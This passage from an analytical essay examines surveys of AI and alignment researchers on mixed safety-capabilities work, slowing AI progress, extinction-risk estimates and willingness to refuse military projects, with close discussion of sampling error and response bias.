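These respondents underestimated how many others shared their opinion, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. AE Studio discusses the result under the heading of the false consensus effect, but that term refers to overestimating how many others agree. Pluralistic ignorance can sustain itself, because a researcher who thinks her colleagues condemn mixed work may keep quiet about her own view, and then her colleagues hear mostly from the people who do condemn it.

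The direction of the gap is clearer than its size, because the two ratings measure different things. Respondents' ratings of their own views show how strongly they agree, while their ratings of the community show how confident they are in a claim about the whole group. Suppose 60% of a group disagrees with a statement and every member knows it. Each member might reasonably choose "somewhat disagree" for the community, and the chart of predictions would then show 100% disagreement, 40 points above the true figure, although nobody had made a mistake. This effect can't explain why the predictions in this survey pointed in the opposite direction from the answers, but it is a good reason not to subtract one chart from the other. AE Studio suggests that a future survey could let people predict the whole distribution of answers.

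A more serious concern is that respondents predicted the views of the whole community, but AE Studio checked their predictions against only the respondents' own views. If the researchers who didn't respond are more hostile to mixed work, the predictions could have been right.

One result suggests that the sample is not very different from the field. The same respondents predicted very accurately how promising the community would find different research directions. They expected it to rank evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability first and theoretical work last, and the sample did. If the sample were very different from the field, these predictions should have been wrong too. But a sample can share the field's views on research topics and still differ from it on whether capabilities work is acceptable.

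Respondents misjudged their colleagues on other subjects too. They overestimated how much the community values high intelligence and underestimated its support for making alignment more multidisciplinary. On two other questions, they thought their colleagues were more alarmed about AI than they were themselves. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did, and respondents were more hopeful than they expected their colleagues to be that the field would make significant progress on alignment before AGI arrived. This may be because the most alarmed researchers write the most or have the most readers. Free-text comments described the field as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few thought leaders, which fits this explanation, but AE Studio had a language model summarise the comments, so its article doesn't show how many people made this complaint. The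 survey may instead have attracted unusually calm people, which would produce the same two results.

### Why the same people wanted a slowdown

More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", while 70% rejected a ban on mixed research. If everyone answered both items, at least 30% of the sample, or about 38 people, supported a pause or slowdown but also rejected the ban, because the two shares add up to at least 130%. The overlap could be twice as large.

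These views are consistent, because a slowdown would restrain everyone, including the companies that train the largest models, while a ban on mixed alignment research would mainly restrain people who are trying to make the models safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI is ten years away and that alignment research accounts for 2% of capabilities progress. If every alignment researcher stopped work, AGI would arrive about two and a half months later, but the world would lose ten years of alignment research. If capabilities research ran at half speed instead, AGI would arrive ten years later and alignment research could continue throughout. Respondents generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed, which is a reason to want both more time and more of the research.

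However, the statement combines two policies. Someone who wants a complete halt and someone who wants companies to go at a quarter of their current speed would both agree with it. Berg defended the wording because he and his colleagues wanted to know whether alignment researchers find the current pace acceptable, and the "or" makes no difference for that purpose. That is a fair defence, but it means the figure doesn't show support for a pause. AE Studio comes close to claiming that it does with the heading "Alignment researchers support a pause".

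The company also tried to predict each person's answer from their scores for personality and moral values, using a random forest, a standard machine learning method. For the item on slowing down, the most useful score was liberty, which measures how much a person values individual freedom and resists government control. Berg concluded that liberty seems to mediate (help explain) researchers' willingness to support a pause. The analysis shows only that the score helps predict the answer, not that valuing liberty causes it. Still, two researchers who were equally afraid of AI might plausibly give different answers because one trusted governments less.

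### Does alignment work add too little to matter?

According to AE Studio, respondents tolerate mixed research because they think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work is unlikely to speed it up much further. This fits the first item and the support for a slowdown. But AE Studio does not back this claim about respondents' reasons with any survey item on how much they thought alignment research contributes to capabilities.

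Respondents could have given the same answers for other reasons. Some might think that alignment research speeds AI up considerably but is still worth doing, because nobody can make AGI safe without it. Christiano defended RLHF by arguing both that it sped AI up only slightly and that it was a necessary first step. Other respondents might have rejected the ban only because it was so broad, and would have supported one limited to projects with, say, a 50% chance of a major advance. Self-interest may also have influenced the answers, since nearly all the respondents do alignment research and the ban would have stopped much of it.

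The company's explanation accounts less well for disagreement with the second statement. A researcher who is sure that alignment work adds nothing to capabilities could still think that the two goals conflict, for instance because every advance in capabilities leaves less time for alignment. That view of alignment work therefore gives her no reason to disagree with the statement. A belief that some research serves both goals explains the disagreement much better.

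*The case for a negative alignment tax* is also hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation. An alignment tax is the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe instead of building an unsafe one. If the tax is negative, making the system safe also makes it better at its tasks. The post argues that researchers were probably wrong to expect a large tax, and cites the 70% and 65% results near the start. But if safety methods also make AI more capable, then alignment research does contribute to capabilities, whereas the earlier explanation was that respondents think it contributes very little. Someone could believe both if the contribution were real but tiny compared with everything else. They are still different reasons for tolerating mixed research, and the published percentages don't support one over the other. The company isn't a neutral judge of this, since it wrote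 that the prediction gap was particularly interesting for its own alignment agenda.

Anyone with the public data could partly test the company's explanation, because respondents also said whether they expected AGI within five years. Those who did presumably think capabilities are advancing fastest, so if the explanation is right, they should have rejected the ban more often than the others. Finding no such difference would count against the explanation, though finding one wouldn't prove it.

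### How far the sample can be trusted

If the company had drawn its respondents at random from a large population, the sampling error for a share *p* among *n* people would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

either way, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 125 people this is at most about 9 percentage points, when *p* is 50%, and slightly less for the results here.

| Statement | Result | Range for a random sample |
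|---|---|---|
| Mixed research should not be done | About 70% disagreed | 62% to 78% |
| The two goals are mutually exclusive | About 65% disagreed | 57% to 73% |
| Support for pausing or dramatically slowing | Over 60% agreed | 51% to 69%, if the figure was 60% |

All three would still be majorities after an error of this size. But the sample wasn't random, and the formula doesn't account for error caused by who chose to answer.

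One commenter thought this error was large. They had started the survey because it was described as fairly short, but gave up when they found it long and full of compulsory questions they didn't care about. They guessed that the people who finished it valued their time less, were less involved in the field and were "more junior", often without full employment in alignment. They also expected many researchers to be wary of a little-known for-profit company, though they called all this speculation.

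AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample was receiving some kind of funding for alignment work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It pointed to a list of about two dozen organisations with at least one respondent, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. It also calculated that donating $40 for 15 minutes of work valued people's time at $160 an hour.

This shows that most respondents did work on alignment, but it doesn't refute the charge that they were junior. Funding can mean a short grant, and one respondent from OpenAI is enough to put OpenAI on the list. The company's own figures partly support the commenter. Only about 40% of respondents had been involved for two years or more, so about 35% had been involved for between one and two years. Most respondents were under 30. However, 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.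 The commenter suspected that some of these organisations were small and informal, and the published list doesn't show whether they were.

Another respondent raised a related problem. They had heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for people entering the field. The camp was short of money and they wanted to earn it $40, though they weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other organisation. Berg answered that the camp had publicly said it needed funds, which could explain its popularity, and that only 7 of 124 participants reported being involved with it.

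The same respondent filtered the data and found that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. If the two groups were about equal in size, a 20-point difference would seldom arise by chance, although someone who compares enough items will eventually find one. More experienced researchers may have been less keen on slowing down, though most still supported it.

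AE Studio says that its key results held up when it excluded various groups of respondents, but it could easily have missed a real difference of 10 percentage points between junior and senior researchers. If the 125 respondents were split in half, the halves would have to differ by roughly 16 points before a standard test could distinguish the difference from chance.

Even so, the sample would have to be badly skewed to reverse the main result. Suppose the survey missed all senior researchers, and they make up half the field. If 70% of the other half reject the ban on mixed research, a majority of the whole field rejects it as long as more than 30% of senior researchers do. Nothing in the dispute suggests that senior researchers are hostile enough to mixed work to fall below that level, and many of them lead the projects that a ban would stop.

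### Later polls

AE Studio recommended that communities test their beliefs about themselves fairly regularly, and it called for a more precise follow-up on how alignment researchers see capabilities work. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey's two statements with a comparable group since. A more recent project, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, put questions about disputed issues in alignment to a panel of 15 people, including the writer Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. It also invited forum readers to answer them, and the organisers planned to compare the two sets of answers. One panellist changing their mind moves a result by almost 7 points, so the panel is better suited to finding disagreements than to measuring how common each view is. The organisers said that many people they had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community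 stands, which suggests that alignment researchers still don't know what their colleagues think.

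## The AI Impacts surveys: AI authors on the pace and value of progress

Unlike the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, most people who publish AI research have not chosen to work on safety. AI Impacts has surveyed this wider group four times, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Respondents split evenly between those who would be most hopeful if AI advanced faster and those who would prefer it slower, while 72% wanted more safety research, Portfolio reports. AI Impacts didn't ask whether it is acceptable to take a capabilities job, so the answers bear on that question only indirectly.

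### How AI Impacts reached its respondents

For the first round, in 2016, the researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied, according to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The response rate fell to 10% in the fourth round.

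*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had similar views to those from the original two, so changes in the results don't seem to come from the wider pool. AI Impacts has also kept nearly all its questions the same.

The surveyors email each author individually rather than posting an open link. In 2023 they announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid people to take part. AI Impacts says it sent about 2,000 people $50 each. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

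The survey takes about 15 minutes. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts shows most of them to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents, and for some topics it also randomly varies the wording. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw each ordinary question answered it. Some critics saw how few answers particular questions had and mistakenly concluded that the other respondents had skipped them.

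### How fast AI should advance

AI Impacts asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In the fourth round, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current rate and 34% a slower rate. The slower group includes the 9% who chose "much slower", up from 5% in 2023.

These figures can support opposite headlines, because 63% of respondents didn't want AI to slow down and 63% didn't want it to speed up. Both totals include the middle group, and neither shows that researchers agree about pace.

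The rise in "much slower" is probably real, because a difference of four percentage points would be larger than chance usually produces even if only a quarter of respondents saw the question in each year. But 9% is far below the 60% or more of alignment researchers who told AE Studio that they supported "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI. Part of that gap must come from the questions. AE Studio asked people whether they supported a policy, while AI Impacts asked respondents to pick the one speed that would make them most hopeful. Someone who picks "somewhat slower" might also accept a dramatic slowdown if the alternative were the current pace. In either survey, someone who wants slower progress wouldn't necessarily turn down a capabilities job.

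AI Impacts published the answers 21 months after collecting them. The newer Cybernews figure, nearly 40% in favour of slowing down, doesn't show that support has grown since 2024. Even if the 103 Cybernews respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. Cybernews also asked specifically about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about global progress in general.

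### Good and bad outcomes

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This standard is stricter than many definitions of AGI. Respondents were asked how likely HLMI was to have good or bad long-run effects on humanity, with "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" as the worst outcome.

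In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. AI Impacts concluded that there were few confident optimists or pessimists.

The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). In a separate survey from 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median answer to a similar question was 2%, and respondents were optimistic overall about how human-level AI would affect society.

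A second question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer doubled between the third and fourth rounds:

| Result | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2047 | 2042 |
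| Most optimistic with "much slower" progress | 5% | 9% |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median, unlike the mean, jumps straight from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. In 2024, 51% did across three versions of the question combined, and 26% gave at least 25%.

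Respondents worried more about misuse than about AI escaping human control. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. A smaller share, 46%, thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Cybernews also asked about long-run effects. Playtech reports that 48.5% expected them to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. Optimists still outnumbered pessimists, but the 48.5% isn't directly comparable with the 68% from 2023. Cybernews asked each person for a single verdict, so someone who thought good outcomes were only slightly more likely than bad ones could have chosen a middle answer, while AI Impacts would have counted that person as an optimist.

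### More safety research, at the same speed or faster

Respondents agreed much more about safety research than about pace. In the fourth round, 72% thought society should give safety research more or much more priority, and respondents had already broadly agreed on this in 2023.

Since 72% of respondents wanted more safety research and 63% preferred AI progress to continue at its current speed or faster, at least 35% must have wanted both, apart from sampling error.

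The 72% should therefore not be counted as critics of capabilities research. The question is about priority relative to the present level, which may be very low. Suppose 2% of AI researchers work on safety and a respondent would like 6%. She wants the field to triple, which is surely "much more", but she would be content for the other 94% to work on something else, and she may well expect to be one of them.

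### Who doesn't answer

Nine out of ten people who received the fourth survey didn't reply. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is.

A reader made this objection to the 2023 round in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggesting that researchers who weren't concerned about AI might never have opened the survey. The reader proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 people and paying them much more, perhaps $100 each. If a quarter accepted, this would cost about as much as AI Impacts spent on payments and produce only 1,000 responses. That could still be a better survey, because a larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who responds.

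Paul Christiano, whose defence of RLHF appears earlier, replied by asking how large the bias could be. He considered the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and supposed that concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others. If *s* is the concerned share of respondents and *r* is how many times as likely they are to reply, their true share of the field is

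$$p = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}.$$

If *s* is 40% and *r* is 3, *p* is about 18%. The same bias would reduce the 51% in the fourth round to 26%. These would be large corrections, but a quarter of the field would still give at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe. For the true figure to be 10%, about half of all concerned researchers would have to have replied and only about 5% of the rest, which is hard to believe given such a vague invitation.

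The result on pace is more sensitive to response bias. If people who prefer slower progress were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the even split in the survey would correspond to true shares of about 20% for slower and 41% for faster. With the same bias, supporters of more safety research would still be a majority, since they would have to be about 2.6 times as likely to reply for their true share to be only half.

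AI Impacts has looked for this kind of bias in several ways. In 2023, about 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and extinction didn't come up until the third page. AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the pool. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their underrepresentation would make the field look less worried than it is.

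Safety enthusiasts can't have produced the 2023 survey's median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment by responding in large numbers. The most persuasive check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest, and the median was also 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little".

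This check doesn't rule out response bias, because people who have barely thought about the future of AI but still agree to a survey on it may differ from those who ignore the invitation. It also covers only the risk estimates from 2023, when the response rate was 15%, and not the answers on pace or the fourth round. And it can't account for researchers at frontier AI companies who no longer publish and so were never invited.

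### Must a worried researcher think her own work is wrong?

AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at several per cent, and some readers infer that the researchers must disapprove of their own work. It would be strange for an engineer to keep building a bridge that she thought had a 10% chance of collapsing and killing everyone on it.

But in the fourth round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar, and 63% preferred the current speed or a faster one. At least 14% must therefore hold both views, again apart from sampling error. These people see a substantial risk but don't want AI to slow down, so it would be rash to assume that they think their own work is wrong.

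They may expect very large benefits. Suppose a researcher thinks that a five-year delay would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million lives on average. But about 300 million people die in any five years, and if she thinks advanced AI would prevent more than 27% of those deaths, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevents. She'd reach the opposite conclusion if she also counted people who could live in future centuries, or if she thought a delay would reduce the risk by much more. We can't tell from her 10% estimate which of these she believes.

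Others may think their work is irrelevant to the risk. The survey goes to people in many parts of AI, and someone who works on reading medical scans may believe that the danger comes from a few companies training huge general models. That is a good defence if her work is unconnected to the danger, but not if she means only that her contribution is small. Suppose that the roughly 20,000 authors on the mailing list were jointly responsible for a 10% risk of extinction and shared it equally. Each would account for a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction, which for 8 billion people amounts to 40,000 expected deaths.

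That calculation assumes that the risk falls when a researcher leaves, but she may think it wouldn't, because someone else would do the work. Her 10% forecast already assumes that thousands of other researchers will carry on, so she might still say 10% if she quit tomorrow. She could be wrong about how easily others would replace her, as 80,000 Hours argues, but she wouldn't be contradicting herself.

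Some researchers believe that their work makes a catastrophe less likely. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in autumn 2026 with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Asked why he stays, he said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are over-represented, so the interviews can't show how common either attitude is. Nanda's reason also wouldn't justify staying for someone whose job is simply to make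 models more capable.

Many respondents may not have drawn any conclusion. In the check that reassured AI Impacts about bias, people who could barely remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%. Some may have first come up with a number during the 15-minute survey. Portfolio also cites a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher can think a catastrophe fairly likely by any normal standard and still worry mainly about something else.

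The inference will be correct for some people. A researcher may think her work is wrong but continue because she likes the salary or has a family to support, and she'd give the same answers as a colleague with a clear conscience. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents about their own work. To tell these two kinds of researcher apart, it could ask a random subset whether their own research makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and then ask those who say "more" why they still do it.

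## Surveys on work that researchers would refuse

Surveys about work that AI researchers would refuse have mostly asked about military projects, and the answers varied greatly with the project. In 2019, 31% of machine learning researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on weapons that can target and fire on their own. Only 6% strongly opposed having researchers work on military logistics. AI Impacts asked researchers about the future of AI, but not about work they would turn down.

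### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a survey emailed in September and October 2019 to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it. Compared with 446 nonrespondents whom the researchers looked up, respondents were more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%) and to be PhD students (33% against 20%), so the results represent researchers at universities better than those at companies.

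Each respondent saw two of three kinds of work, picked at random, and rated their support for researchers in their country doing each, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The three kinds were lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and algorithms to improve the military's storage and transport. The survey defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them.

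| Work | Average answer | Strongly oppose | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance | −0.3 | 20% | 4% |
| Military logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% |

The last column comes from a follow-up question shown only to opponents, who chose from a list any actions they would take if their own organisation decided to research the technology. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project and 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign. That 42% of opponents is 31% of everyone who saw the question about these weapons, so about three quarters opposed the work at least somewhat. A quarter of that whole group said they would speak out publicly to the media or online.

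Most opponents of each kind of work, even logistics, said they would protest in milder ways, by avoiding the project, raising their concern with a superior and signing a petition.

Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used computer vision to support military operations. Google made the decision after employees protested. Of the respondents, 59% supported the decision and 9% opposed it.

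### One client, five projects

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed people in industry for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper's title, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, comes from two respondents' reasons for and against working with the Defense Department. The researchers used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 of them and received 160 replies, a rate of 4%.

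With a response rate this low, the results could be heavily biased. The survey team tried leaving defence and security out of the invitation, but this made no discernible difference to the response rate. That suggests the topic wasn't the main reason people didn't reply, but those who did may still have had unusual views on the military.

Most respondents did not object to the Defense Department itself as a client. When asked how they felt about working on an AI project it funded, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

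The researchers then ran an experiment. Each respondent read about a contract that their employer was considering, and said how willing they would be to work on it. There were five versions, assigned at random:

- predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief
- the same for global disaster relief, together with US allies
- augmented reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle
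- the same headsets, together with US allies
- AI for the department's back-office work

In the US disaster relief group, 86% were willing to do the work, compared with 42% in the US battlefield group. The groups had only 21 and 19 people, so the real difference could be anything from about 17 to 71 percentage points. Involving allies made no significant difference.

Respondents were less willing to work on the back-office project than on disaster relief, though the back-office project has no obvious victims. Some may have found it dull. Interesting problems were the most popular reason for working with the department, so low willingness doesn't always mean a moral objection.

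CSET also asked what respondents would do if their employer bid for the contract. Overall, 36% would ask to be on the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid it. For the battlefield projects, avoiding the work was the most common choice. The three least common choices were resigning or threatening to resign, joining a public protest and speaking out publicly.

That looks very different from the 31% in Zhang's survey, but the surveys asked about different projects. A soldier wearing a headset still decides whether to fire, and many people who dislike battlefield work would object far more to a weapon that fires without a human decision. CSET's respondents also worked at companies, where they could more easily imagine their employer getting such a contract and what they would lose by leaving.

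A larger survey by the research organisation RAND, of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, supports CSET's main result. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, reports that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on Defense Department projects, and that their views varied with how the work would be used.

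### Is it unethical to build a system that others can misuse?

Outside military work, the clearest evidence comes from a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people in the field whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many of their colleagues they expected to agree.

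The organizers ran the survey in May and June 2022 and advertised it on mailing lists, on Twitter and at a conference. They counted 6,323 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them (about 5%) took part. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the field's main professional association. The answer scale had no midpoint, so respondents had to lean one way or the other unless they said that a question was badly posed or that they didn't know enough to answer. The percentages exclude people who gave those responses.

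Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use to do harm. Agreement was higher among women (74%) than men (53%). Michael and colleagues admit that the statement is vague, since the answer depends on how easy the misuse is and how the developer releases the system.

Yet 89% agreed that NLP research had done more good than harm so far, and 87% expected this to be true in future. Leaving aside people who took no side, at least 48% must therefore have both condemned releasing easily misusable systems and thought the field had done more good than harm. That is at least four fifths of those who condemned such releases.

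On average, respondents predicted that 57% would agree with the statement about misuse, almost exactly the real figure, though individual predictions could still be far off. The average prediction was also accurate on whether governments should regulate NLP systems, but 31% of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree, when 41% did.

They predicted views on the value of the field much less accurately, underestimating agreement with both statements about its effects by more than 15 percentage points. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be over-represented in public discussion. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey also seemed to overestimate their colleagues' disapproval, but the NLP result is easier to interpret because respondents predicted a percentage, which the researchers could compare directly with the answers.

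### Use, client and principle

Researchers' willingness to work on a project clearly depends on how the technology will be used. When CSET changed the project but kept the client the same, willingness fell by about half. There is less evidence on whether the client matters, because none of the three surveys offered respondents the same project for different clients. Zhang's question about surveillance changed both the use and the client, replacing the military with intelligence agencies.

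Still, some researchers seem to object to the client. In CSET's survey, respondents who felt negative about Defense Department work gave more weight to who was funding a project, and they were much more likely to say they disagreed with the department's mission. In Zhang's survey, researchers working in the US rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 out of 3, while the American public had averaged 1.56 on a similar question. A future survey could separate objections to the client from objections to the work by offering the same weather-prediction project from the Defense Department, a civilian agency and an insurance company.

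Two people can also oppose the same use for different reasons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of the public in nine countries, tries to isolate objections of principle. One of its statements is that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Someone who agrees with that should still object to a weapon that never hits a civilian, but someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes might accept a sufficiently accurate one. Zhang's question asks only whether respondents support or oppose the work, so it can't distinguish between these two people.

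In CSET's survey, 45% of those who felt negative about working with the department said they would be more willing if the project was administrative or had no combat use, but only 9% said they would be if the threat to the US from foreign adversaries increased. Among those who already felt positive, 40% would be more willing if the threat grew. The argument that a rival country will build the technology anyway may therefore appeal mainly to people who already feel positive about working with the department.

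Asking researchers what they would do reveals more than their moral opinions. A researcher who says that autonomous weapons are wrong has given a moral opinion. If she says she would resign over them, she has also considered, perhaps hastily, her savings, her chances of finding another job and whether leaving would achieve anything. Many researchers may therefore disapprove of work that few would resign over, so widespread disapproval doesn't show that an employer would have trouble finding staff.

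### Students who applied anyway

The three main surveys all took place before the release of ChatGPT, so they are out of date. Research on companies is also limited. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that there is little beyond anecdotal case studies on whether ethical concerns make AI firms less willing to work with the Defense Department.

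*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the US about their job searches. Unlike the older surveys, it includes companies to which respondents had actually applied, and it compares what they said with what they did. It recruited through university departments and Reddit, so there is no response rate, and few of the respondents are likely to be AI researchers.

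On average, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job. Nearly two thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Of the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 30% were concerned or strongly concerned about the military using their work, and 48% weren't concerned at all.

When respondents had expressed a concern and also applied to a company with a record on that issue, the survey showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked whether the examples changed anything. Only 55% of these respondents explicitly said they would now be less likely to apply. Some of the others needed a job badly or thought the company would hire someone else. Others said it depended on how close their own role would be to the harm.

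The study doesn't follow people as far as a job offer, so it probably misses some who would apply for a job but then turn it down. One respondent said that a company's cloud services for the military wouldn't stop them from applying but "would be a factor in accepting a role".

Abdalla and colleagues also report that respondents underestimated how much their field cared. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought the field was strongly concerned. As in AE Studio's survey, the format may exaggerate the gap, because respondents had to choose a single answer for the whole field.

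### Why resignations may fall short of the surveys

Project Maven gives a rough idea of how many employees who oppose a project actually resign. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Maven in 2018, and Aiken and colleagues report that "several" resigned. If 42% of 3,000 signatories had resigned, Google would have lost more than 1,200 people.

The comparison is unfair in one respect. Maven's software recognised objects in images but didn't fire at them, so the 42% might have been lower if Zhang's question had described Maven. It is also unclear how many signatories threatened to resign. The survey combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is a much smaller sacrifice. If 31 out of 100 employees honestly chose this option and all began with a threat, none would have to resign once the managers dropped the project. Google did give way, so a better test would be a company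 like Microsoft, which kept bidding for a Defense Department cloud contract despite staff protests and won it in 2019.

But there are also good reasons to think that people overstate their readiness to leave. A respondent who has just said that she strongly opposes autonomous weapons may feel that she ought to be willing to act on it, and choosing "resign" in a survey has no consequences for her. Most of Zhang's respondents were academics, whose employers were unlikely to make them face that choice. Someone facing a real decision has to think about rent, a visa or colleagues who rely on her, and she can usually start with a milder step, such as signing a statement, as employees of AI companies did in the 2026 open letter.

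Researchers also have to know about a project to resign over it. In CSET's survey, only 17% said they always knew who funded the projects they worked on. Work that begins as general research may gain a military customer later, after the researcher has moved on. Survey respondents, by contrast, are told exactly what the work is for.

Researchers can also refuse work without resigning. CSET asked 72 people whether concerns about the Defense Department had ever affected their decisions at work. The most common effects were on where they worked and which projects they took on. Someone who never applies to a defence contractor because of such concerns has also refused the work. A count of resignations therefore understates how many people refuse, although the surveys may still exaggerate how many would resign.

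### Why the answers don't carry over to capabilities research

Respondents to a question about autonomous weapons learn from it what the technology does and who will use it, and they can easily imagine the victims. Capabilities research has no single use or victim. A method that halves the cost of training a model could help to build a weapon, a cancer-screening tool and a homework assistant, and its inventor may never learn about most of the uses. She can't decide whether to work on it based on its intended use, as CSET's respondents did with disaster relief and the battlefield.

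Refusing particular clients wouldn't address the concerns of someone worried about existential risk, who fears that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control whoever paid for it, even a hospital. An engineer who would never work for the military might think capabilities research is harmless, while another might willingly improve military logistics but refuse to make frontier models more capable.

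The NLP statement about misuse seems closer to capabilities research, since people can easily use a general-purpose language model in harmful ways. But it doesn't show that 59% of the field objected to building such models, because it covers systems that are both built and publicly released. Respondents may have disagreed about whether a company has released a model if it sells access but keeps the parameters secret. An engineer who only makes training faster might not think the statement applies to her.

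Michael and colleagues also found that 72% of respondents thought the field focused too much on scaling up models. Scaling is capabilities research, but this is a complaint about the field's priorities. Respondents who shared this view also tended to think that private companies had too much influence and that the carbon footprint of large models was a major concern. Someone can hold all of these opinions without thinking it wrong to take a job scaling up models.

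Objectors' options also differ. Most opponents in Zhang's survey would avoid the project, and a Google engineer who objected to Maven could ask to work on maps instead. At a frontier AI company, making models more capable is the main business. A researcher who objects to that might be able to join a safety team, but otherwise she may have to leave. Having so few alternatives might lead more people to resign, or to stay and persuade themselves that the work is acceptable.

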